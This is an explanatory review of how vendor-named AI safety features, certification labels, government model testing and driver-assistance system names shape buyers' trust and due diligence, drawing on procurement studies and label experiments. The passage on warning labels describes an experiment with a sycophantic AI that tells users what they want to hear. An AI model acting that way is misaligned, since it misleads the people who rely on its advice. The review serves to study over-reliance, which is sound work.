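# How branded safety features change buyers' risk assessments of AI products

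## What branded safety features are and when relying on one is reasonable

A branded safety feature is a protective function, or a bundle of them, that a vendor sells under its own name. In AI products the function is often a guardrail, which is software that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs. Salesforce, for instance, sells a bundle of such protections as the Einstein Trust Layer. Buyers see these names alongside seals, certificates and news of government tests, all of which bear on their worry that the product will leak data, give harmful answers or not work. Most organisations partly investigate these risks themselves before buying, which procurement staff call due diligence, and partly rely on other people's assurances.

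Taking someone else's word is often sensible, since no bank or city council can retest everything it buys. It becomes over-reliance when a buyer trusts a feature or mark for more than it was built, tested or certified to do. One source of over-reliance is a scope gap, the difference between what a feature or mark covers and what the buyer thinks it covers. A possible result is displaced scrutiny, which is a check the buyer would have made but skipped because a feature or mark was present. Either can occur without the other, since a buyer may misread a certificate but test the product anyway, or read it correctly and still skip a worthwhile check. Displaced scrutiny is hard to observe because a buyer who didn't make a check may never have intended to.

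### How an organisation buys an AI product

In a large company, the business unit that wants a product makes the request to buy it. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (Thota and Dulam, 2026) describes the approval process for software that a vendor hosts and the customer uses over the internet. The unit fills in a form about the data involved, the countries where the vendor will store it and how long a replacement would take to find. The answers put the purchase in one of five risk tiers, and the tier determines how deep the review goes. A vendor-risk team then sends the vendor a questionnaire and reads its evidence. The evidence usually includes a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on whether a service company's security controls meet a set of US criteria), a certificate under the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and the summary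 of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Before the company may sign, the team must rate the vendor, list the clauses that the contract must contain, such as deadlines for reporting a breach, and record a decision to accept or reject the risk.

This process is recommended, but Thota and Dulam say that in current practice procurement, vendor-risk and security staff each work alone. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, advises also involving legal, privacy and ethics staff in AI purchases.

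Public bodies buy in a similar way, but more formally. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. A full purchase in these cities begins with a published request for proposals. In one city, ten evaluators scored an IT proposal from 1 to 15 on each of several criteria, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. IT reviewers commonly looked at security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. They did not typically ask whether the AI did its job, because reviewers of ordinary software assume that it works as its makers intended.

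Most AI, however, reached these cities by other routes. Employees bought cheap subscriptions on a purchasing card, accepted free tools or donations, or joined a contract that another government had already signed. In several cities, no reviewer heard about the AI until later. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) reports interviews in which university staff described much the same thing in departments that buy cloud software at $40 a month. Purchases like these may get no scrutiny that a mark could displace.

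Buyers tend to encounter a named feature and a certificate at different points in procurement. Sales representatives can mention the feature in their pitch, before the review begins, and Johnson and colleagues found that these representatives had considerable influence on what city staff understood about AI. The vendor may also give the feature's name in the questionnaire, as the answer to how it prevents data leaks. Certificates and audit reports go to the risk team with the evidence. Buyers scrutinize products less after signing the contract. In a poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, only 36% of institutions with a procurement process for AI said they reviewed AI products again as the products changed.

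### Four kinds of assurance

The vendor of a branded safety feature chooses its name, decides what the name covers and can change both. The protection may be excellent, but a buyer can learn that only from tests of how the feature works, not from its name. It is useful to know who ran those tests and what they ran them on.

Vendor self-disclosure is a document in which a seller answers a buyer's questions about its own product, with no outside check. One widely used form is the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions and comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed sheets for *Disclosure or Marketing?* and found that 21 contained no performance results; 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number for it. Several vendors told interviewers that they saw the sheet as a chance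 to show off the product. A completed form is still useful because thin or evasive answers are a warning, but a false answer looks the same as a true one. A participant in *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* said of security questionnaires, "if they're going to lie to you, you have no way to detect".

A certification mark is a seal or certificate in which a body other than the seller states that a product or organisation meets a given standard. It is better evidence than a questionnaire because someone outside the company has examined the product or organisation. Buyers sometimes treat the two as interchangeable, however. Interviewees in *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of Danish software firms, said that a questionnaire could replace an audit report that a vendor could not supply.

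A mark may also certify something other than what concerns the buyer. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often use SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's basic practices, but that no comparable scheme covers how a model behaves, whether it is biased or whether it suits the task. A vendor's mark also does not cover the customer's own settings. In 2024, intruders used stolen credentials to enter the accounts of more than 165 customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, and took about 560 million records belonging to Ticketmaster. Investigators found no fault in Snowflake's platform. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity beyond the password, which Snowflake left to its customers to enforce. Thota and Dulam blame vendor reviews that overlooked this, but they infer the oversight from the breach and cite no record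 of what Ticketmaster's reviewers read or believed.

Another risk is that weaker sellers may seek a mark more eagerly than sound ones. This is called adverse selection, and privacy seals on websites are a well-known example.

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced AI models, often before release, but does not certify them as safe. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It checks whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks or act without supervision, and it looks for ways around their safeguards. In describing its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it gives no warranty for the accuracy of its feedback, and that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It keeps its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of results.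 The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that the science is too young for such tests to work as certification.

As the business magazine Raconteur told its readers, due diligence therefore stays with the organisation that deploys the model. The institute does not assess what a model will do in a particular company or industry, and the deployer is liable if something goes wrong. Yet the same article calls the tests a "trusted vendor" stamp and compares the institute to a body that issues safety standards for power tools. Both descriptions are too generous, because a power-tool standard sets a level that the tool has to reach, whereas the institute does not award a pass. A busy purchaser can make the same mistake and treat the tests as a certification.

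A buyer also cannot assume that the institute has seen a given model, because it has no legal power to demand access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own review. The companies had already launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access resumed after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

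### When a mark justifies skipping a check

How much a mark should reassure a buyer depends on how often flawed products get it. Suppose, for example, that one product in ten has a serious flaw, and that 90% of sound products and 60% of flawed ones get the mark. A flaw costs the buyer $1 million. The buyer's own check costs $20,000 and catches 80% of flaws in time to avoid the loss.

Take 1,000 such products, 900 sound and 100 flawed. The mark goes to 810 of the sound ones and 60 of the flawed ones, so 60 of the 870 marked products have a flaw. That is about 6.9%, down from 10%. (Among the 130 products without the mark the figure is 40 in 130, or 31%, so a missing mark is much bigger news than a present one.) For a marked product, the check saves on average

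0.069 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 ≈ $55,000

and costs $20,000. The buyer should still make it, and comes out about $35,000 ahead.

Skipping the check pays only when the chance of a flaw is below $20,000 ÷ (0.8 × $1,000,000), which is 2.5%. If *q* stands for the share of flawed products that get the mark, the condition is

0.1*q* ÷ (0.81 + 0.1*q*) < 0.025

which holds when *q* is below about 21%. So the certifier would have to stop roughly four flawed products in five, where the one in the example stops two in five. Over-reliance then has a price. A buyer who wrongly believes that only 10% of flawed products get through will put the risk at 1.2%, skip the check, and give up $35,000 on the average purchase while reasoning impeccably from a bad number.

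The size of the possible loss also matters. With the other figures unchanged, the mark should change the buyer's decision only if a flaw would cost between $250,000 and about $362,000. Below that range, the check isn't justified even without the mark, and above it, the check is justified even with the mark.

The assumption that the buyer's check works as well on marked products as on others is doubtful. If the certifier looked for the same faults by the same methods, the flawed products it missed will be the ones whose flaws are hard to find, and the buyer's check will catch fewer than 80% of them. If it catches fewer than about 29%, it is no longer worth $20,000. A buyer does better to spend the money on checking whatever the certifier did not examine, which requires knowing what the mark covers.

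### Four accounts of what marks do to buyers

The arithmetic gives the sensible response to a mark. What buyers actually do is in dispute, and four accounts compete.

According to the displacement account, a mark lowers the reviewer's sense of risk, so the reviewer skips checks that no longer seem worth the time. Even a diligent reviewer with forty vendors in the queue must rank them somehow, and a familiar seal makes the whole product feel safer, including the parts the certifier never examined. Thota and Dulam list a similar problem among the recurring failures of corporate purchasing, in which firms treat approval of the vendor as proof that the product is ready for use and skip the later review of their own configuration.

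Defenders of delegation reply that many of the missing checks would have been worthless. A privacy specialist in one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied described asking vendors for an R-squared value, a measure of statistical fit, when nobody available could judge the answer. Staff in these cities wanted a third party to vet AI systems for them. A specialist can test a product once for a thousand customers, and having each customer repeat the test without that expertise would add cost and little safety. In the invented example, a buyer whose own check catches fewer than 29% of flaws is right to rely on the mark. The European Union allows financial firms limited delegation. Under its rule, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, they may use certificates and vendor-supplied audit reports to oversee technology suppliers, but "shall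 not over time rely solely" on them.

On the cover account, reviewers ask for certificates to protect themselves. If an approved product fails, a reviewer with a certificate on file can show that the procedure was sound instead of having to defend a personal judgement. So a reviewer may insist on a mark without believing that it is strong evidence about risk. One university participant in *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* asked vendors to send their assessment reports "so we can keep those on record", which is equally consistent with this account and with ordinary record-keeping. US bank regulators have tried to deny institutions such cover. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states that a bank's use of third parties does not diminish its own responsibility. But an employee who has to explain a bad purchase to a manager may still find the certificate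 useful.

It is also possible that marks hardly matter. In the university interviews, nine participants said features, robustness and reliability mattered in a purchase, and nine said budget did. Security came up later in the process. City employees said some purchases went ahead after the vendor had failed the city's own standards, because the people who reviewed AI could not block them. Buyers can't use a certificate to choose between sellers if every serious seller holds it, and buyers who have already decided on price would not have examined the product more closely without one.

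Displacement, delegation and cover all predict a fall in checking, so a fall alone doesn't show which account is right. They make different predictions about what the reviewer privately believes and which checks disappear.

| Account | Private estimate of risk when a mark is present | The reviewer's own checks | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls by more than the mark's accuracy warrants | Fall, even on matters outside the mark's scope | Competent reviewers drop cheap, useful checks that the certifier never made |
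| Delegation | Falls in line with the mark's accuracy | Fall only where the certifier does the job better; the time goes elsewhere | Reviewers resume checking when they learn that the certifier is lax |
| Cover | Barely moves | Give way to collecting documents | The mark loses its effect when nobody can later blame the reviewer |
| Marks hardly matter | Barely moves | Stay as they were | Taking the mark away changes neither the checks nor the purchase |

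The cleanest test would give comparable reviewers the same product file, randomly include or omit the mark, and record both their risk estimates and the checks they order. Interviews are weaker evidence here because reviewers who relied on the mark to protect themselves from blame have good reason to say afterwards that they were delegating the assessment.

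## Experiments that put certification labels on AI systems

Several research groups have run part of that test by randomly assigning people to see an AI system with or without a certification label, then comparing how much the two groups trust the system. Random assignment matters because certified products may differ from uncertified ones in other ways. The participants so far have been members of the public, not professional reviewers. Most of the systems were fictional, and the main outcome was usually a questionnaire answer.

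### Trust, vigilance and reliance

Stated trust is what people report, for instance by rating their agreement with "I can depend on" the system. Vigilance is a readiness to watch the system for mistakes, and researchers tend to measure it by questionnaire too. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or giving it money to invest. A reviewer's decision to skip a check is also behaviour, but the reviewer usually makes it before anyone in the organisation has used the product.

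*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) suggests that people form an impression of how trustworthy a system is, which guides their trust and then their behaviour. If the impression is too favourable, they may supervise the system less closely. This is the mechanism behind the displacement account, in which the label is one source of the impression.

However, trust and behaviour don't always change together. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tells users what they want to hear. Participants saw either no warning, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a sycophancy warning that also stated the impact this could have. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and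 trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. But the warnings had little effect on how far people took the AI's advice. A certification label is meant to raise trust rather than lower it, but it too might change trust ratings without changing behaviour much.

### Labels that raised trust

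Most of this research builds on *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. The study found that labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the model performed were harder to settle this way.

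Three later experiments reuse scenarios from that survey. The first, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), asked 128 people to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Half of them saw a certification label and an explanation of it. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence ("MyJob is competent"), its goodwill and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being"), and their intention to use such systems. The label raised the competence rating by 0.95 points, the goodwill rating by 0.84 and the intention to use by 1.10.

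The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The plain label raised the competence rating by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63.

The jump from 0.95 to 2.06 is odd. The scenario, the plain label and the procedure were the same in both experiments, and the gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For both experiments, the researchers recruited volunteers, most of them living in Germany, through social media and direct messages. The data probably come from a master's thesis, Glaum (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Some volunteers may have known the researchers, guessed what they hoped to find and answered accordingly. The paper gives no sign that this happened, but the size of these effects is less certain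 than their direction.

The third experiment had a much better sample: 846 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated two invented systems. For some participants the systems decided on job interviews and university places, and for the others they recommended music and television series. Half of the participants saw the detailed label on one of their two systems. That system scored 5.06 for competence with the label and 4.27 without it, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Goodwill ratings rose by 0.81 standard deviations and the intention to use by 0.43. The label raised the average intention from slightly below the neutral point of the scale to 4.04, almost exactly neutral.

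The label worked about as well for job applications as for music, contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had found. This may be reasonable, since a label gives the same evidence about a system's flaws whether the system picks songs or job candidates. People should check more when the stakes are higher, but participants in these experiments had nothing to check.

The goodwill ratings are more troubling. After reading that an expert panel had verified that the system met certain criteria, participants in the third experiment became more willing to agree that recruitment software cared about their well-being. The European requirements cover effects on society, but not concern for an individual applicant. This looks like a scope gap, although nobody asked participants what they thought the label covered. De Almeida and colleagues had expected the label to affect perceived competence more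 than perceived goodwill, but found this only in the second experiment.

They also conclude that the label makes people want to use a system by making them trust it. In their statistical model, the label has no separate effect on intention to use the system once trust is taken into account. That is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. Only the label varied at random, and participants answered the questions about trust and intention in the same sitting, so anyone who liked the system for whatever reason would tend to score high on both.

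### Labels that made no difference

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally left trust in the AI system unchanged. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense if they were delegating their judgement to the issuer, since a seal is only as reliable as the organisation that awards it. But participants already had their opinions of the issuer before the study, and people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI.

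The same researchers found that participants most wanted a seal to verify the AI system, but verification seals were also the kind they understood least. A vendor who supplied one would therefore meet a real demand, but from people who would have trouble knowing what the seal meant.

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A test covers only the cases that the testers try, whereas a proof could guarantee, for example, that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a proof impresses people more than a certificate does.

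In one experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an online bank's advisor should invest. One group dealt with an AI advisor called FinBot and received no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot had passed formal verification, and a fourth had a human advisor.

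Average trust in FinBot, on a five-point scale, was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The human advisor received about €59,700 on average, significantly more than the pooled average for the three versions of FinBot.

With about 130 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect on trust ran from a fall of roughly 0.3 points to a rise of 0.1. That range excludes increases like those de Almeida and colleagues observed. People gave the certified advisor about €2,800 more than the uncertified one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about €4,900 less to €10,400 more. The certificate could have had a commercially useful effect on investment that the experiment was too small to detect.

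The proof changed only how sure participants felt that they knew how FinBot worked. Those who read about it had learned only that someone had proved FinBot correct, but their average rating was 3.30 out of five, compared with 2.95 for those who had no assurance. A reviewer who felt similarly well informed might ask a vendor fewer questions, but the experiment didn't measure this.

At the end, participants learned how their money had done after five years. Some had gained 10% a year and others had lost 3% a year. These returns affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof did.

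### What people assume about products without a label

A label can also lower people's ratings of competing systems. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who saw a label on one system in their pair rated the other 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no label on either. The difference is 0.23 standard deviations, about a third of what the label added to its holder's score. Intention to use the unlabelled system also fell by about 0.3 points, but its goodwill rating did not reliably change.

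Participants who saw a system without a label were told that it "has not received a certification label", after learning that some AI systems had one. De Almeida and colleagues included the sentence so that everyone would be equally aware of labels and no one would be unsure of a system's status. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of certification, but participants could easily have taken the sentence to mean that the system had been submitted for certification and failed. In a shop, a product without a certificate doesn't mention one, so a label may harm competitors less, and benefit its holder less, than it did in the experiment.

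The wording can't explain all of the benefit, because the label's effects were at least as large in the first two experiments, where the comparison group saw no such sentence. Those experiments had weaker samples, though. The sentence is also less artificial in corporate purchasing than in a shop, because a vendor without certificates has to tell the reviewer much the same thing when a questionnaire asks about them.

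Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, studied what people assume when a product has no label. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, each with a picture and a brand logo. Twelve carried a traffic-light label that rated how well the product met the European requirements as green, yellow or red. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. People were also willing to pay more for a higher rating. The four unlabelled products scored about the same as the yellow ones. Advertising slogans made no difference, and a product's label did not affect later ratings of its brand.

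Pfeuffer calls the treatment of unlabelled products a bias, because participants assumed middling trustworthiness without evidence. A simpler explanation is that people who know nothing about a product choose the middle of the scale. She replies that participants saw the unlabelled products mixed in with labelled ones and so had something to compare them with. But someone who has just seen red and green labels may place an unlabelled product between them because they don't know where else to put it. It also isn't obvious that the middle is the wrong guess for an unfamiliar product.

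Whether buyers are wrong to treat a missing label as a yellow one depends on which sellers go without a label. If buyers treat the two alike, the maker of a weak product is better off avoiding the assessment than risking a red label, while makers who expect a green label have the most reason to apply. Buyers should then think worse of unlabeled products than Pfeuffer's participants did, and how much worse depends on how common labels are. In the invented example with the $20,000 check, most sound products had the mark, so its absence tripled the risk of a serious flaw. When hardly any products have been assessed, a missing label means very little. Pfeuffer proposes making labels with several levels compulsory, so that makers could not opt out.

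### Before and after people use the system

The experiment most relevant to displaced scrutiny measured trust, vigilance and reliance together. Magdalena Wischnewski and three co-authors presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. Its 644 participants used an AI system for identifying bacterial infestation. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and whether it was reliable. The figures here are provisional because they come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an automated summary of the paper on an AI consultancy's website.

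Before using the system, participants gave the certified version an average of 3.53 for trust and the uncertified version 3.19. The averages for vigilance were 3.67 and 3.87, so people who believed the system was certified were slightly less inclined to watch it for mistakes. This is the most direct support for the displacement account in any of these experiments, but the difference in vigilance is only about 5% of the scale's length if the scale had five points, as Wischnewski's published trust questionnaire does.

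After participants had used the system, their trust and vigilance depended on how reliable it had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. But when a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of participants' expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust. Tausch and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with results mattering more than assurances once participants had seen how the system performed.

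This suggests that a misleading certificate may do limited harm to people who use a product every day, provided they can see the system's mistakes. But purchasers usually sign the contract before they have much experience of the product, which is the stage when the certificate had its effect in this experiment. Many of the failures that worry purchasers are also rare or hidden. A chatbot may work well for two years before it leaks customer records, and until then its users would have no bad experience to correct their first impression.

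According to OwnYourAI, certification improved "appropriate reliance", especially when the system was unreliable, because people followed correct advice more often. This result needs careful interpretation because the measure was relative AI reliance, which researchers usually define using cases where a person first answers incorrectly, the AI answers correctly, and the person can then switch.

Suppose someone classifies 20 images alone and gets eight wrong. The AI is right about five of those eight, and the person accepts its answer on four, so relative AI reliance is four out of five, or 80%. The measure leaves out the images that the person had right and the AI had wrong, where over-reliance would appear, and the summary gives no result for them. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would score 100% while also adopting all of its mistakes. The certificate may have helped people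 tell good advice from bad, or it may have made them more willing to accept both.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that reported average trust or an equivalent effect. The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The percentage for the bacteria experiment is again based on an assumed five-point scale.

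| Experiment | Participants | What the comparison group saw | Change in trust with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 volunteers, mostly in Germany | No label | +16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second, plain label | 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany | No label | +34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 panel members, nearly all in the UK | A statement that the system had no label | +13% |
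| Bacteria experiment, before use (OwnYourAI) | 644 online participants | An uncertified system | +9% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 panel members in Germany | No information about quality | −2.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

One proposed explanation is that labels help only products that people already distrust. Tausch and colleagues report that Wischnewski and colleagues used this idea to explain why their seals had generally failed. In this account, a label adds nothing once trust passes a certain level, called the tipping point. The explanation doesn't fit the experiments in the table very well. Without a certificate, FinBot's trust score was 54% of the way up its scale, and the comparison systems in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues and in the bacteria experiment were almost exactly as far up theirs. Scores from different questionnaires are only roughly comparable,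 but these don't suggest that FinBot started out with more trust than the others.

Nationality doesn't explain the difference either. FinBot's certificate didn't sway Germans, but the first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues found large effects with mostly German volunteers. Pfeuffer's German-speaking participants also responded strongly to her traffic lights.

The wording that accompanied the label is a better candidate. De Almeida and colleagues presented their label as one for "trustworthy AI", awarded after experts had checked the system. Tausch and colleagues told participants what each mark left out. Participants read that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes, and immediately afterwards that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The version with the proof included a warning that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes.

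If the warning is why the certificate had no effect, printing a mark's limits next to it would be a simple way to reduce over-reliance. The experiment can't establish this, because no group saw the certificate without the warning. Such warnings may also lead people to give a mark less weight than it deserves. Tausch and colleagues described a proof that would have guaranteed the property it covered, but it did not increase participants' trust in the system.

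A label's effect may also depend on how much other information people have. Tausch and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh the arguments for a claim and sometimes rely on easy cues, such as a seal. Participants who rated MyJob had little more than a short description of the system, so the label was most of what they knew. FinBot's clients answered questions about their finances and studied a portfolio of bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies before deciding, so the certificate was only a small part of the information they had.

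A procurement file also contains much more than the certificate, which suggests that the weak effect is the better guide to a careful review. A reviewer with ten minutes to assess a $40 subscription is more like the person rating MyJob. Marks would therefore have the most influence on small purchases, where companies have the least other evidence and where, as the US city and university interviews showed, there may be no formal review for a mark to replace.

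Some experiments also made the label hard to miss. Pfeuffer's participants saw a series of products that differed mainly in the colour of a light, so it was obvious that the light was supposed to matter. People often try to give researchers a sensible answer, which in this case was to prefer green. FinBot's clients each saw only one advisor, so they couldn't compare different marks. But this difference can't be the main reason either, because the volunteers in the first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues also saw only one system.

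The wording and the amount of other information together probably explain more of the disagreement than the other factors do. Researchers could easily test this by showing the same certificate with and without a statement of its limits, in each case alongside either a little or a lot of other information.

### From a questionnaire to a purchase

None of the reported results shows a buyer deciding to skip a review. The closest is the drop in vigilance before use in the bacteria experiment, but that concerned watching a system work, not investigating its maker. To observe whether a label replaces buyers' own scrutiny, researchers would have to offer participants a check that takes effort, such as running a test or reading a report, and count how many chose it.

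Most of the experiments also can't show that trust was too high. MyJob and Pfeuffer's fridges do not exist, so there is no true level of trustworthiness to compare with the ratings. Pfeuffer assigned the label colours at random and did not tell participants how a product earned one. Her results show that people understand and accept the labels, but whether this is desirable or dangerous depends on how accurate the labels are. The bacteria experiment is more useful here because the researchers controlled how well the system performed.

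Professional reviewers may respond differently from the public, though it isn't clear in which direction. OwnYourAI, a second paper at the same 2026 conference, examined what experts and lay users think of AI certification and want from it. Both groups thought that high-risk AI needs mandatory certification suited to its context, with real-world testing and frequent verification. They could still react differently to a particular certificate.

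Pfeuffer found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to her labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less than other participants did. They may have better understood why the requirements behind the labels mattered. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing about certifiers, which is what would lead a reviewer to ask how many products fail the assessment.

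Unlike reviewers at work, participants in the experiments also had no manager to answer to if the system failed. They had no reason to want a certificate as protection, so the experiments did not test whether this motive affects buyers. Participants also saw an unfamiliar label only once, and De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that this novelty may limit how well their results apply outside the experiment. A vendor-risk analyst sees the same few certificates every week and may barely notice them, or may notice only when one is missing.

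Company rules could also weaken the link between trust and checking. Under the tiered approval process that Thota and Dulam recommend, reviewers would have to complete every required check, even if a certificate reassured them. The certificate could still affect how thoroughly they check and whether they follow up on an odd answer from the vendor.

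## The names of driver-assistance systems

Unlike a certification label, a product name does not reflect an outside judgement, but it may affect what people expect the product to do. The best evidence comes from cars, because several carmakers sell driver assistance with the same level of automation under very different names. Partial automation, or Level 2 in the engineering standard, controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

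### What people assume from a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results of a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, in late 2018. Interviewers picked two of five Level 2 systems at random for each driver and asked which behaviours would be safe while using them. They told drivers each system's name but not who made it or how it worked, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

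In a survey reported in Sumagaysay (2019), *Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology*, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot. The figures for the other systems ranged from 21% for Traffic Jam Assist to 33% for ProPilot Assist. About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist is very unlikely to be due to chance. More people also thought it safe to read, text or look at the scenery with Autopilot, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

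The answers did not match well with how the systems worked. Four of the five systems warned drivers who let go of the wheel. Cadillac's Super Cruise instead used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, yet only 27% of respondents thought letting go was safe with it. Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature".

The other four names differed much less from one another, so the survey is better evidence that "Autopilot" misleads than that product names in general do. "Autopilot" was also probably the best known of the five. Some respondents will have recognised it as Tesla's and answered from advertisements or news stories, in which case the percentages reflect the product's reputation as well as its name.

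Tesla objected that the survey did not represent people who owned or had used Autopilot. The objection is fair for how owners drive, but it matters less for purchasing, because buyers also see a name before they know the product. Owners do seem to think differently. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The table compares Teoh's results with the share of those users who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, a figure relayed by Slashdot.

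| System | Drivers in Teoh's survey who thought it safe to let go of the wheel | Regular users comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% | 53% |

The two questions are different, but Super Cruise's move from last to first is still striking. The likely reason is that driving with their hands in their laps teaches people to relax, whatever the system is called. People who like automation may also have been more likely to buy a Cadillac that offered it. Either way, a name probably influences people most before they have used the product, as the certificate did in the bacteria experiment.

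### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) ran an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that motoring clubs support, and avoided the problem of famous names by inventing two. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, they trained 90 drivers from the Washington area to use the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, after covering its logos. Half learned about a system called AutonoDrive and half about one called DriveAssist. Each driver read a booklet, watched a video or sat through a demonstration, then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway and answered many of the same questions again.

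The groups differed in more than the system's name. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist driver kept hers on her lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video described the system's abilities energetically but read its limitations quickly in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher personally vouched for the system. Neither version left out important safety information or said anything false.

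The design therefore can't separate the effect of the name from that of the description, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge. Separating them would take two more groups, one given the AutonoDrive name with the cautious description and one given the opposite pairing. The experiment tests a whole sales presentation that is accurate but slanted.

The slant made a large difference. AAA's *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* reports that 42% of the AutonoDrive group wrongly thought the system could avoid a car steering into them from the side, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to say that the system would make them more comfortable eating while driving (65% against 27%) or using a handheld phone (45% against 13%).

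Yet 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to keep paying attention and be ready to take over at any time. They understood the disclaimer about their own role but still overestimated the system. A simple comprehension check would miss this kind of scope gap.

On the road, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and the DriveAssist group 77%. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this is a sign of confidence rather than misuse. More worryingly, when the system unexpectedly stopped steering, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take back the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's own summary (2020), published under the same title, lists this among the key findings, but the evidence is too weak for that. The percentages represent roughly eight drivers and two, and the study's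 main comparison, which used a four-second limit, found no reliable difference between the names.

Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study that gives clearer evidence on attention, although it used a more advanced system. Drivers who had read an introduction written to promote trust in the system looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and crashed more often than drivers who had read one written to lower trust.

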